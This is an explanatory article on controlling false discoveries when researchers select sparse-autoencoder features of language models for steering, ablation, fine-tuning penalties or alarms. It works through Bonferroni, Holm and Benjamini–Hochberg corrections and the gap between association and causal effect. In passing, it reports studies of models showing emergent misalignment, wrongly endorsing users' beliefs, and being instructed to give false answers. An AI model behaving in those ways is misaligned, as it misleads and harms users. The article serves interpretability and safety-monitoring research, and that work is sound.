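# Controlling false discoveries when choosing which internal features of an AI model to intervene on

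## Background: from a dictionary of features to a short list of targets

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, compute their outputs. Researchers often look for the few parts of a model that govern some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or giving malicious advice, so that they can change or monitor it. They usually start with tens of thousands to millions of candidates, and some of those that look relevant do so only by chance. Statisticians call selecting one of these a false discovery. Researchers in other fields that search long lists, especially genetics, have spent decades learning to limit false discoveries.

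### Activations, components and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and updates the list layer by layer. All the numbers the model computes between input and output are called its activations. Two kinds of built-in component, attention heads and neurons, make most of the updates. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the current token's numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to it and uses the result to update the list.

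*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to find, for example, a neuron that fires only on lies and could serve as a lie detector. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, and packs in more directions than the list has entries. This works because only a few concepts are present at any one time.

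To recover the directions, researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that they train separately on activations recorded from the model. The first layer, the encoder, takes a token's activations x and computes one number for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i and b_i are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

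x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + f_3(x) d_3 + …

The vector d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is the feature's activation on that token. Training penalises both the squared error of the rebuilt activations and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most feature activations to zero on any given token, which is what "sparse" means. The full set of features is the dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), like many other papers, calls the dictionary's entries latents, to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts the model may or may not be using.

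Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. About 65% of the features in that dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, but the roughly 12 million that did are all candidates. Smaller dictionaries also add up to many candidates, because researchers train one for each layer. For Qwen3.5-27B, the Qwen Team (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026) released dictionaries of about 80,000 features for each of 64 layers, or about five million candidates in total.

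Even a large dictionary may not contain the feature a researcher wants. Sharkey and colleagues report that a usable feature, or small set of features, for a given concept is missing more often than not. For instance, dictionaries trained on ordinary web-style text generally lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts have them. Dictionaries also reconstruct activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So a researcher can't assume that a dictionary contains many real targets, or even one.

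### Four uses of a chosen feature

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the model's activations, h, while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd. A positive α promotes whatever the feature does and a negative α suppresses it. Steering a feature can strengthen the intended behaviour and still have unwanted effects. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B with a single refusal feature. On XSTest, a test set of safe and unsafe requests, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95%, but refusals of safe ones also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%.

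Ablation removes a feature's contribution. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines it as setting the feature's activation to zero, or to a reference average, at each token. The size of the edit therefore depends on how active the feature was. Setting the activation to zero changes nothing at a token where the feature is inactive, whereas steering changes the model's activations at every token where the researcher applies it.

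Both of these act on a running model without changing its weights. A developer can also penalise a feature during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They added a penalty to the training loss that applies only when fine-tuning pushes a chosen feature past its level in the original model, in the direction associated with misalignment. The penalty grows with the square of the excess. At one penalty strength, this cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average over six domains, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points.

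The fourth use leaves the model's computation unchanged and treats the feature as a trigger for an alarm or a further intervention. The Qwen Team built a toxicity detector that flags a text if any of a few chosen features fires on any token. On English texts held back from the selection, the best version scored above 0.90 on F1, which combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But if one of the chosen features is a false discovery that also fires on harmless text, the detector will flag every harmless text that feature fires on.

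### The usual order of work

Researchers make a short list in much the same way whatever they plan to use it for. They gather prompts that bring out the behaviour and prompts that do not, run the model on both, and score every feature, typically by how much its average activation, or the share of texts on which it fires, differs between the two sets. Some instead compare two versions of a model, before and after fine-tuning, on the same prompts. Researchers then keep the top-ranked features, from a handful to a thousand, and test each one by steering or ablating it and watching the behaviour. They test the features that pass on new prompts that played no part in the selection, and use those that pass again. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) went from 2.1 million features in one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o to a final ten.

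The ranking is the weak point because it always puts some features at the top, even if nothing in the dictionary bears on the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the explanations of the 200 features at the extremes of its ranking. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and instead tracked prompt structure, the layout of a conversation or particular tokens. It kept around 30 features per model as candidates for steering. Reading labels removes the plainly irrelevant features, but one with a plausible label can also be on the list by chance, and the researcher needs some arithmetic to account for that.

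### How many hits come from chance alone

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 2.1 million features and a few hundred prompts, half of which draw a deceptive answer from the model. For each feature, she measures the gap in average activation between the two halves. The null hypothesis is that the feature lacks the property she is testing for, here a link with deception. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. She can estimate it by shuffling the "deceptive" and "honest" labels thousands of times and counting how often a gap at least that large appears. Many fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

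Now suppose that no feature in the dictionary has anything to do with deception. Each still has a 5% chance of passing the cut, so she should expect 2,100,000 × 0.05 = 105,000 hits. Every one is a false positive, a feature that passes although its null hypothesis is true. The expected number stays at 105,000 even if many features overlap and rise and fall together, since averages add up regardless. (Features that never fire on her prompts cannot pass, so a dictionary with many dead features gives fewer.)

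The opposite mistake, a false negative, is failing to select a real target. Power is the probability of selecting a real target. A researcher who selects nothing has no false positives but also no power, so an error rate means little unless the power is reported too.

The family-wise error rate (FWER), one of several measures of error across a whole search, is the probability of at least one false positive. For J independent tests of true null hypotheses, each with cut α, it equals 1 − (1 − α)^J. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* gives an FWER of 40% for ten tests and 99.4% for a hundred at a cut of 0.05. For 2.1 million tests, at least one false positive is practically certain. A list with one false positive among a hundred entries counts as a failure under the FWER, just as a list made up entirely of false positives does.

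For a short list of features, the more natural quantity is the false discovery proportion (FDP), which is the number of false selections divided by the total number of selections, or zero if nothing is selected. Nobody can observe the FDP in a real search, because nobody knows which selections are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected FDP over repetitions of the whole procedure. *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* gives this definition and credits it to the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg.

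The proportion of false hits depends heavily on how many features are truly relevant, which the researcher does not know. The table compares the usual significance cutoff of 0.05 with a cutoff of 0.00001, assuming a dictionary of 2.1 million features and 80% power at both cutoffs. If 100 features are truly relevant, 80 of them pass at either cutoff, along with roughly 105,000 false hits at 0.05 or 21 at 0.00001.

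| Real targets in the dictionary | Real hits at 80% power | False hits, cut 0.05 | Share false, cut 0.05 | False hits, cut 0.00001 | Share false, cut 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 105,000 | 100% | 21 | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 105,000 | 99.99% | 21 | 72% |
| 100 | 80 | 104,995 | 99.9% | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 104,950 | 99.2% | 21 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 104,500 | 93% | 21 | 0.3% |

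With the same cut of 0.00001, nearly every feature on the list is a real target if the dictionary holds a thousand of them, but most are false hits if it holds ten. Ioannidis made this point about medicine in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). The chance that a significant finding is true depends on how likely it was beforehand, the power of the study and the significance level. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives the formula: the odds that a finding is true after the study equal the odds before it, multiplied by power divided by the cut. With 100 real targets, the odds beforehand are about 1 to 21,000. A cut of 0.05 multiplies them by 0.8/0.05, or 16, leaving about 1,300 false hits for every real one. A cut of 0.00001 multiplies them by 80,000, so real hits outnumber false ones by nearly four to one.

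The shares in the table are averages, and the share in a single search can be higher or lower. In the row with 100 targets, one run might produce 15 false hits at the strict cut and another 28. With 80 real hits in each run, the FDP would be 16% in the first and 26% in the second. Overlapping features make the FDP vary more between runs, because a chance pattern in the prompts that lifts one feature tends to lift its near-copies too.

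The strict column also makes the strict cut look better than it is, because it holds power at 80% when power would fall with a tighter cut on the same prompts. For a standard two-sided test with normally distributed error, a target with an 80% chance of passing a cut of 0.05 has only about a 5% chance of passing a cut of 0.00001. Our researcher would then find five of her 100 targets along with the same 21 false hits, so about four-fifths of her list would be false. To restore 80% power, she would need roughly three and a half times as many prompts.

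Researchers in genetics and brain imaging faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) draws the parallel explicitly. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases that scientists had studied three or more times. Only six replicated consistently, which the paper attributes to publication bias and low power as well as chance. In brain imaging, where one scan covers many thousands of small volumes of tissue, the best-known warning is a scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show brain activity until the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

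## What is being tested: association with a behaviour or control over it

Correcting for the number of tests limits errors only about the null hypothesis that the researcher tested. When she shuffles the "deceptive" and "honest" labels, she tests whether a feature's activation is associated with deception. If she plans to ablate the feature, she needs to know whether the model would deceive less without it. A feature can be strongly associated with deception without influencing it, and a stricter threshold will not exclude such a feature.

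### Four null hypotheses

A researcher looking for intervention targets can test any of four null hypotheses. In the table, D is the average change in the behaviour when she intervenes on the feature.

| Null hypothesis | Exact statement | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| No association | The feature's activation is statistically independent of the behaviour | Shuffle the labels and compare average activations |
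| No added information | The activation is independent of the behaviour, given the activations of all other features | Predict the behaviour with and without the feature |
| No effect | D = 0 | Steer or ablate the feature and measure the behaviour |
| No special effect | D is no larger in size than the change from a comparable random edit | Repeat the intervention with matched random controls |

Rejecting one of these null hypotheses does not settle the others. Suppose one feature responds to deception and another to a stock phrase that accompanies it, so both fire on the same deceptive prompts. The phrase feature is associated with deception but may add no information to the other feature. A feature can also add information without having an effect on the model's behaviour. For example, the model's deception may depend on a direction that is missing from the feature dictionary. A feature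 that tends to fire alongside that direction could then be the best available predictor of deception, even though the model's later layers do not use it. Even when a feature has an effect, the effect may not be specific to that feature, because a large enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model's output.

A feature can also control a behaviour without being associated with it. For example, a feature that is equally active on every prompt has no association with anything that differs between prompts, but ablating it could change every answer.

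If a researcher holds the false discovery rate for association with deception at 5% and selects 100 features, she should expect about five or fewer to have no such association. The number that have no effect on deception when ablated could be anywhere from zero to 100.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that the layer carries information about refusal, but not that it computes refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, she can claim that intervening there works under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

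Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared association, effect and random controls in one experiment. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions, and used a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects truth from the model's activations. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, whereas chance would give fewer than one.

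Ablating a group of 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and ablating a group of 54 flipped 27%. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features did better than the random ones, but the random features matched them only in number. Most features are inactive on any given token, so ablating a few at random barely changes the activations.

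### Estimating an effect without running the intervention

Testing millions of features one at a time for an effect takes too much computation. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead estimate the effects of about two million features together. They start from the loss L on a given completion, which is minus the log-probability the model assigns to it, so less likely completions have a higher loss.

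Let a be the model's activations at one token and d the feature's direction. The dot product a · d measures how far the activations extend along that direction. Mean ablation replaces it with ā · d, where ā is the average activation over many prompts. The exact effect on the loss is

ΔL = L(with ā · d in place of a · d) − L(unchanged)

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in a function by its slope times the distance moved. The distance here is (ā − a) · d. The slope is g · d, where g is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes along each entry of a. Multiplying the two gives

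ΔL ≈ (g · d) × ((ā − a) · d) = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

This is the feature's attribution at that token. It is large when the feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the completion more likely. A feature that could promote the completion scores zero if it is at its average level on this prompt. One backward pass, the computation that also supplies gradients during training, gives g at every token, and the scores for all features then need only dot products.

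Dupre la Tour and Mossing tie the scores to a behaviour by sampling two completions of the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. They subtract the second completion's attributions from the first's, and average over tokens and many pairs.

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant over the whole edit. Suppose the output follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−p), and ablation moves p from 6 to 0. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the first-order estimate of the fall is only 0.015.

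Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the curvature of the network after the edited component, and found that the component's own curvature says almost nothing about it. They propose a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |first-order estimate|)

Here δ is the edit and H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. The score compares the largest term that the first-order estimate omits with the estimate itself. A score near 1 means that the estimate may even have the wrong sign. Computing the omitted term takes about three times as long as a backward pass, and adding it to the estimate corrects much of the error. A version that splits the edit into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang did not measure the extra curvature that a dictionary's encoder can add, so the 82% figure may not apply to features.

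### Why recorded activations cannot settle the matter

Guo and colleagues proved that association is not, in general, a reliable guide to effects, however many prompts a researcher collects. One of their examples is a model with two activation coordinates that have the same value on every natural prompt, so H = (X, X), and an output that copies the second coordinate, F(x) = x₂. Regressing the output on the first coordinate across natural prompts gives a slope of 1. But steering the first coordinate alone changes neither x₂ nor the output, so the first coordinate's attribution is 0.

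A second model could instead copy the first coordinate, F(x) = x₁. Its recordings would be identical to the other model's, because the two coordinates are equal on every natural prompt. But steering the first coordinate changes this model's output by the same amount. More generally, F(x) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂) produces the same recordings for every number t, and the first coordinate's attribution is t. However many recordings a researcher has, she can't tell from them alone whether steering the first coordinate has a positive, negative or zero effect.

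The general proof uses the same idea. Natural prompts show how the output responds along the directions in which activations vary. If an intervention moves activations in other directions, the output's slope there could be anything, unless the researcher can rule out some response functions in advance. In the paper's experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, while a single token's activations had hundreds or thousands of entries. More than 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside the directions the prompts covered. A larger sample would cover more directions, but in the two-coordinate example no sample would cover them all.

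Access to the model's weights solves this particular problem, because the gradient gives the slope in every direction, including directions that no prompt covers.

### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues then measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one dictionary at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks covered facts such as capitals and birthplaces, word puzzles such as antonyms and last letters, patterns to continue from the prompt, and arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to evaluate them.

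Guo and colleagues selected features by testing how much each contributes to predicting the output, allowing for overlap between features, and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for many tests at an FDR of 5%. This left 756 combinations of feature and task that they could evaluate. For 208 of them, or 28%, the estimated effect of ablation was at most a thousandth of a standard deviation. These would be poor targets for ablation, although they are not errors by the standard of the original test, which concerned prediction.

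Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The search had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Attribution predicted both changes closely. It predicted 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, and the measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to outperform, so it illustrates the gap but isn't evidence of how common the gap is.

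They compared each feature's attribution with its probe coefficient, the slope from a regression of the output on the feature's score across natural prompts. The median ratio of attribution to coefficient was 2.8% to 4.6%, depending on the model, so a researcher who read the coefficient as the effect of steering would overestimate that effect by a factor of roughly 22 to 36. Noise in the coefficients does not explain this gap. They ran 20,000 simulations for each model with the true coefficient set equal to the attribution, and the median ratio was never as low as the one observed.

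Attribution agreed with the effects of actual interventions when the interventions were small. In all 380 combinations chosen for their large coefficients, attribution had the same sign as the measured effect of a small steering step, and the median ratio of the two was almost exactly 1. The coefficients, by contrast, were about 130 to 400 times too large.

When ablating a single feature changed the output, attribution correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but still disagreed with attribution about the sign for 16–54% of features.

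Attribution became unreliable under strong steering. Guo and colleagues set the steering strength as a multiple of each feature's highest activation on the evaluation prompts. At that activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 4–24% of the selected features. At five times that activation, it did so for 65–74%. Across 28 combinations of model and task, attribution identified the feature with the largest steering response per unit of strength in all 28 when steering was weak, in 16 at the highest activation, and in five at five times that level. Random choice would succeed in about three. A researcher who plans to steer strongly therefore has to measure the effect at the strength she will use.

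Guo and colleagues ablated sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient. Attribution also did better than their own importance test in 23 of the 28, but the importance test did better on average for Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference included zero. How much a researcher loses by selecting on association therefore depends on the measure of association.

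### Attribution in a search for misaligned behaviour

The tasks in that comparison have short, fixed answers, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to open-ended misbehaviour. Their first case was emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, each pair from the same prompt, and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they also selected the 100 features whose average activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with each feature on both lists, suppressing it in the misaligned model or promoting it in the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions.

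More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same held in the second case, which used 148 pairs of completions to study a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The post plots the typical range of effects from steering with random features, but does not report how many features on each list had effects beyond that range.

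These results support selection by attribution, since the steering test used newly sampled text. But they do not isolate the benefit of the gradient, because the attribution list compared good and bad completions from one model, while the activation list compared two models. Some of attribution's advantage could come from the closer match between the completions.

In both cases, the same feature had the largest difference in attribution. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest increases from any feature on either list. GPT-5 described the texts that most activate this feature as long-form political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and the completions produced by steering with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. A researcher who read only the first description might well not have selected the feature.

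### Labels describe when a feature fires

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so a label is evidence of association. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*) looked at features whose top texts were an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering with these features also produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B.

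In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score the two roles separately. They first use the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, to find the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens rises, weighted by its rank.

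Few of the 6,800 features randomly sampled from two Gemma-2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones. One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Weak steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school" over and over. Steering with a layer 22 feature that had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

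Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text. With the strictest cutoff, the average score was 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and 0.470 in another. Their own runs without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised the scores by 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to scores of 0.191 and 0.140 from an earlier study. The filter also raises the average by discarding concepts whose features do not steer, so it does not help a researcher who needs one of those concepts. The output score is better suited to features that promote particular words, such as "hair", than to a behaviour such as deception, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

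Features that are easier to explain are not much better for steering either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries on three models. They scored each dictionary for steering on AxBench and for interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs.

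The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it does not show how well a single feature's interpretability predicts its usefulness. When Wang, Hu and colleagues kept only the features whose amplification most changed the model's next-token probabilities, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, call the general pattern the "predict/control discrepancy". In their tests on four models, interventions worked better on some features than on others, even for simple topics such as coffee, chess and snow.

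### The case for starting with association

Association is still useful. It is what matters for an alarm, because a feature can reliably warn of a behaviour without causing it. A researcher who wants control also has to narrow millions of features down to a number she can test. Guo and colleagues regard statistics based on association as a good way to find candidates, so long as claims about an intervention rest on evidence about that intervention. Association also works with any label a researcher can attach to a text, such as a grader's verdict, while attribution needs a differentiable quantity, such as the log-probability of a particular completion.

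It can also find things that nobody thought to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that dictionaries are most useful when the concept is not known beforehand, such as a hidden bias in a model's outputs, even if other methods are better at acting on known concepts.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) builds a complete procedure on this division of labour. It correlates each feature's activation while the model writes its answer with whether the answer was good, which requires no backward passes. One version steers with the most strongly correlated feature from every layer at once. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 47% to 74%. It also beat an adapted gradient-based selection method on all seven benchmarks where both ran, so using gradients doesn't always lead to a better choice of features.

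Another version keeps only the features that improve results on validation data when steered. For Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 top-correlated features passed this test on HarmBench, a failure rate of 13%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, only five of the 31 features selected by the same method passed, a failure rate of 84%.

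## Correcting for millions of tests

The researcher with 2.1 million features and two sets of prompts can compute a p-value for each feature, but a threshold of 0.05 would give her about 105,000 false positives even if no feature in the dictionary is linked to deception. Four standard procedures set a stricter threshold. They differ in which error rate they limit and in what they assume about the dependence between tests. Any of them can select no features, whereas a plain ranking always produces top candidates, even when none is linked to deception.

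### The four procedures on 15 tests

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) uses the example of a trial that made 15 comparisons between two heart-attack treatments. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05. The four smallest were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth was for the difference in deaths. The other five were between 0.02 and 0.05.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the error rate α by the number of tests m to get the p-value threshold. Here the threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and three results pass. This keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false positive, at or below α. Each true null hypothesis passes with probability at most α/m, and the probability that at least one passes is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most α. This holds for any dependence between the tests.

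**Holm's method**, from Sture Holm's *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979), compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The fourth p-value is above its threshold of 0.05/12 = 0.0042, so three results pass again. The method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. If m₀ null hypotheses are true, at most m − m₀ real effects can pass before the first true null is tested, so the threshold for that null is at most α/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ true nulls has a p-value below α/m₀ is at most α.

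**Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the false discovery rate (FDR) to a chosen level q. With m tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and selects the k results with the smallest p-values. In the trial, with q = 0.05, the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.0095, which is below its cutoff of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, and no larger p-value meets its own cutoff. The procedure therefore selects four results, including the claim about deaths. A cutoff of t lets through at most mt false positives on average, so if R results pass, mt/R is a cautious estimate of the share that are false. The procedure uses the loosest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR is at most q if the tests are independent.

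**Benjamini–Yekutieli** replaces q with q/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) and otherwise works like Benjamini–Hochberg. For the 15 tests, the sum is 3.3 and three results pass. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that this version limits the FDR under any dependence between tests, and that Benjamini–Hochberg does so under a certain kind of positive dependence.

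### The same procedures on 2.1 million features

The last column of the table shows the number of prompts the researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given target when 500 features pass, divided by the number she needs at a cut of 0.05. The calculation assumes a two-sided test with normally distributed error.

| Procedure | Limits | Dependence allowed | Cut if one feature passes | Cut if 500 pass | Prompts needed |
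|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 | FWER | Any | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 times |
| Holm, α = 0.05 | FWER | Any | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 times |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.1 | FDR | None, or positive | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 times |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, q = 0.1 | FDR | Any | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 times |

Holm's refinement adds almost nothing at this scale, because after 500 selections its cutoff is only 0.02% looser than Bonferroni's. Benjamini–Hochberg's cutoff is a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's, and the researcher should expect up to 50 false features among her 500. Bonferroni needs only about 60% more prompts than Benjamini–Hochberg, so she may prefer its stronger guarantee if more prompts are easy to obtain.

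Under Benjamini–Hochberg, whether a feature is selected depends on how many others pass. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ is enough when 500 features are selected, but when only ten are, the cutoff is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. A behaviour linked to only a few features is therefore harder to find than one linked to hundreds. If no feature is linked to the behaviour, any selection is false, so the FDR equals the FWER and the procedure selects nothing at least 90% of the time.

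The sum in the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is about 15 for 2.1 million tests, which makes the correction stricter than Bonferroni at 0.05 on lists of fewer than eight features. Bonferroni also limits the FDR, because the FDR never exceeds the FWER, so Benjamini–Yekutieli is useful only for longer lists.

Whether the researcher needs it depends on the dictionary. Benjamini and Yekutieli's proof requires positive dependence, which roughly means that a high score for one unlinked feature never makes high scores elsewhere less likely. Near-copies of a feature meet this condition. But a feature for formal prose and one for slang seldom fire together, so a chance pattern that raises one score will tend to lower the other, and the proof doesn't cover such pairs. Still, Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the distribution behind the worst case as "quite bizarre", and the excess error for two negatively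 correlated normal scores is very small. Benjamini–Hochberg seems a reasonable default for a list of features that will go on to causal tests, though its guarantee isn't proved for real dictionaries.

The guarantee also applies only to the list as a whole. If the researcher keeps the 20 features out of 500 whose labels mention lying, any share of those 20 could be false. Running the procedure separately in each layer can also raise the share of false selections across all layers. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that control within separate families of tests carries over to the total if the families are large and none consists only of true nulls. But suppose only one of 64 layers contains real targets, and ten of those targets pass. Each of the other 63 layers has up to a 10% chance of producing at least one false selection, so six or more false features could join the ten.

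### How the p-values go wrong

All four procedures need p-values that are valid even when they are very small. A feature with no link to deception must have at most a 1 in 42,000 chance of passing a cutoff of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

Most features in a dictionary fire rarely. Suppose a researcher has 200 deceptive and 200 honest prompts, and a feature fires on four of them, all deceptive. If she shuffles the labels, all four land in the deceptive group about 6% of the time, so the one-sided p-value can't go below 0.06 however strongly the feature fires. A feature has to fire on at least 15 prompts to reach the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for 500 selections, and on at least 25 to reach Bonferroni's. A rarer feature can reach these cutoffs only if the researcher adds more prompts on which it would fire.

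A t-test can hide this limit because it treats the difference in averages as if it followed a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when most activations are zero and the groups differ in size. Suppose there are 240 honest and 60 deceptive prompts, and a feature fires equally strongly on 20 honest prompts and no deceptive ones. A one-sided t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.000003, so the feature passes comfortably. But because 80% of the prompts are honest, random labels would put all 20 in the honest group about 1% of the time. Exact and permutation tests avoid this error. Their p-values can take only certain values, but the proof by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows for that.

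Correlation between tokens from the same prompt is a worse problem. Suppose each of the 400 prompts has 100 tokens, and the researcher treats the 40,000 activations as independent. If any two activations from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be if they were independent, so test scores spread 3.3 times too widely. An unlinked feature then passes the cut of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ about 20% of the time, giving about 420,000 false hits. The researcher can prevent this by reducing each prompt to one number, such as the feature's average activation, or by shuffling the labels of whole prompts.

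Even one number per prompt is not enough if the prompts resemble each other. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features linked to GPT-2 small's mistakes on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They generated 300 prompts from four sentence patterns and short lists of names, places and objects, and the model failed on 61 of them. Of 24,576 features in one layer, 146 passed a Holm correction at 0.05.

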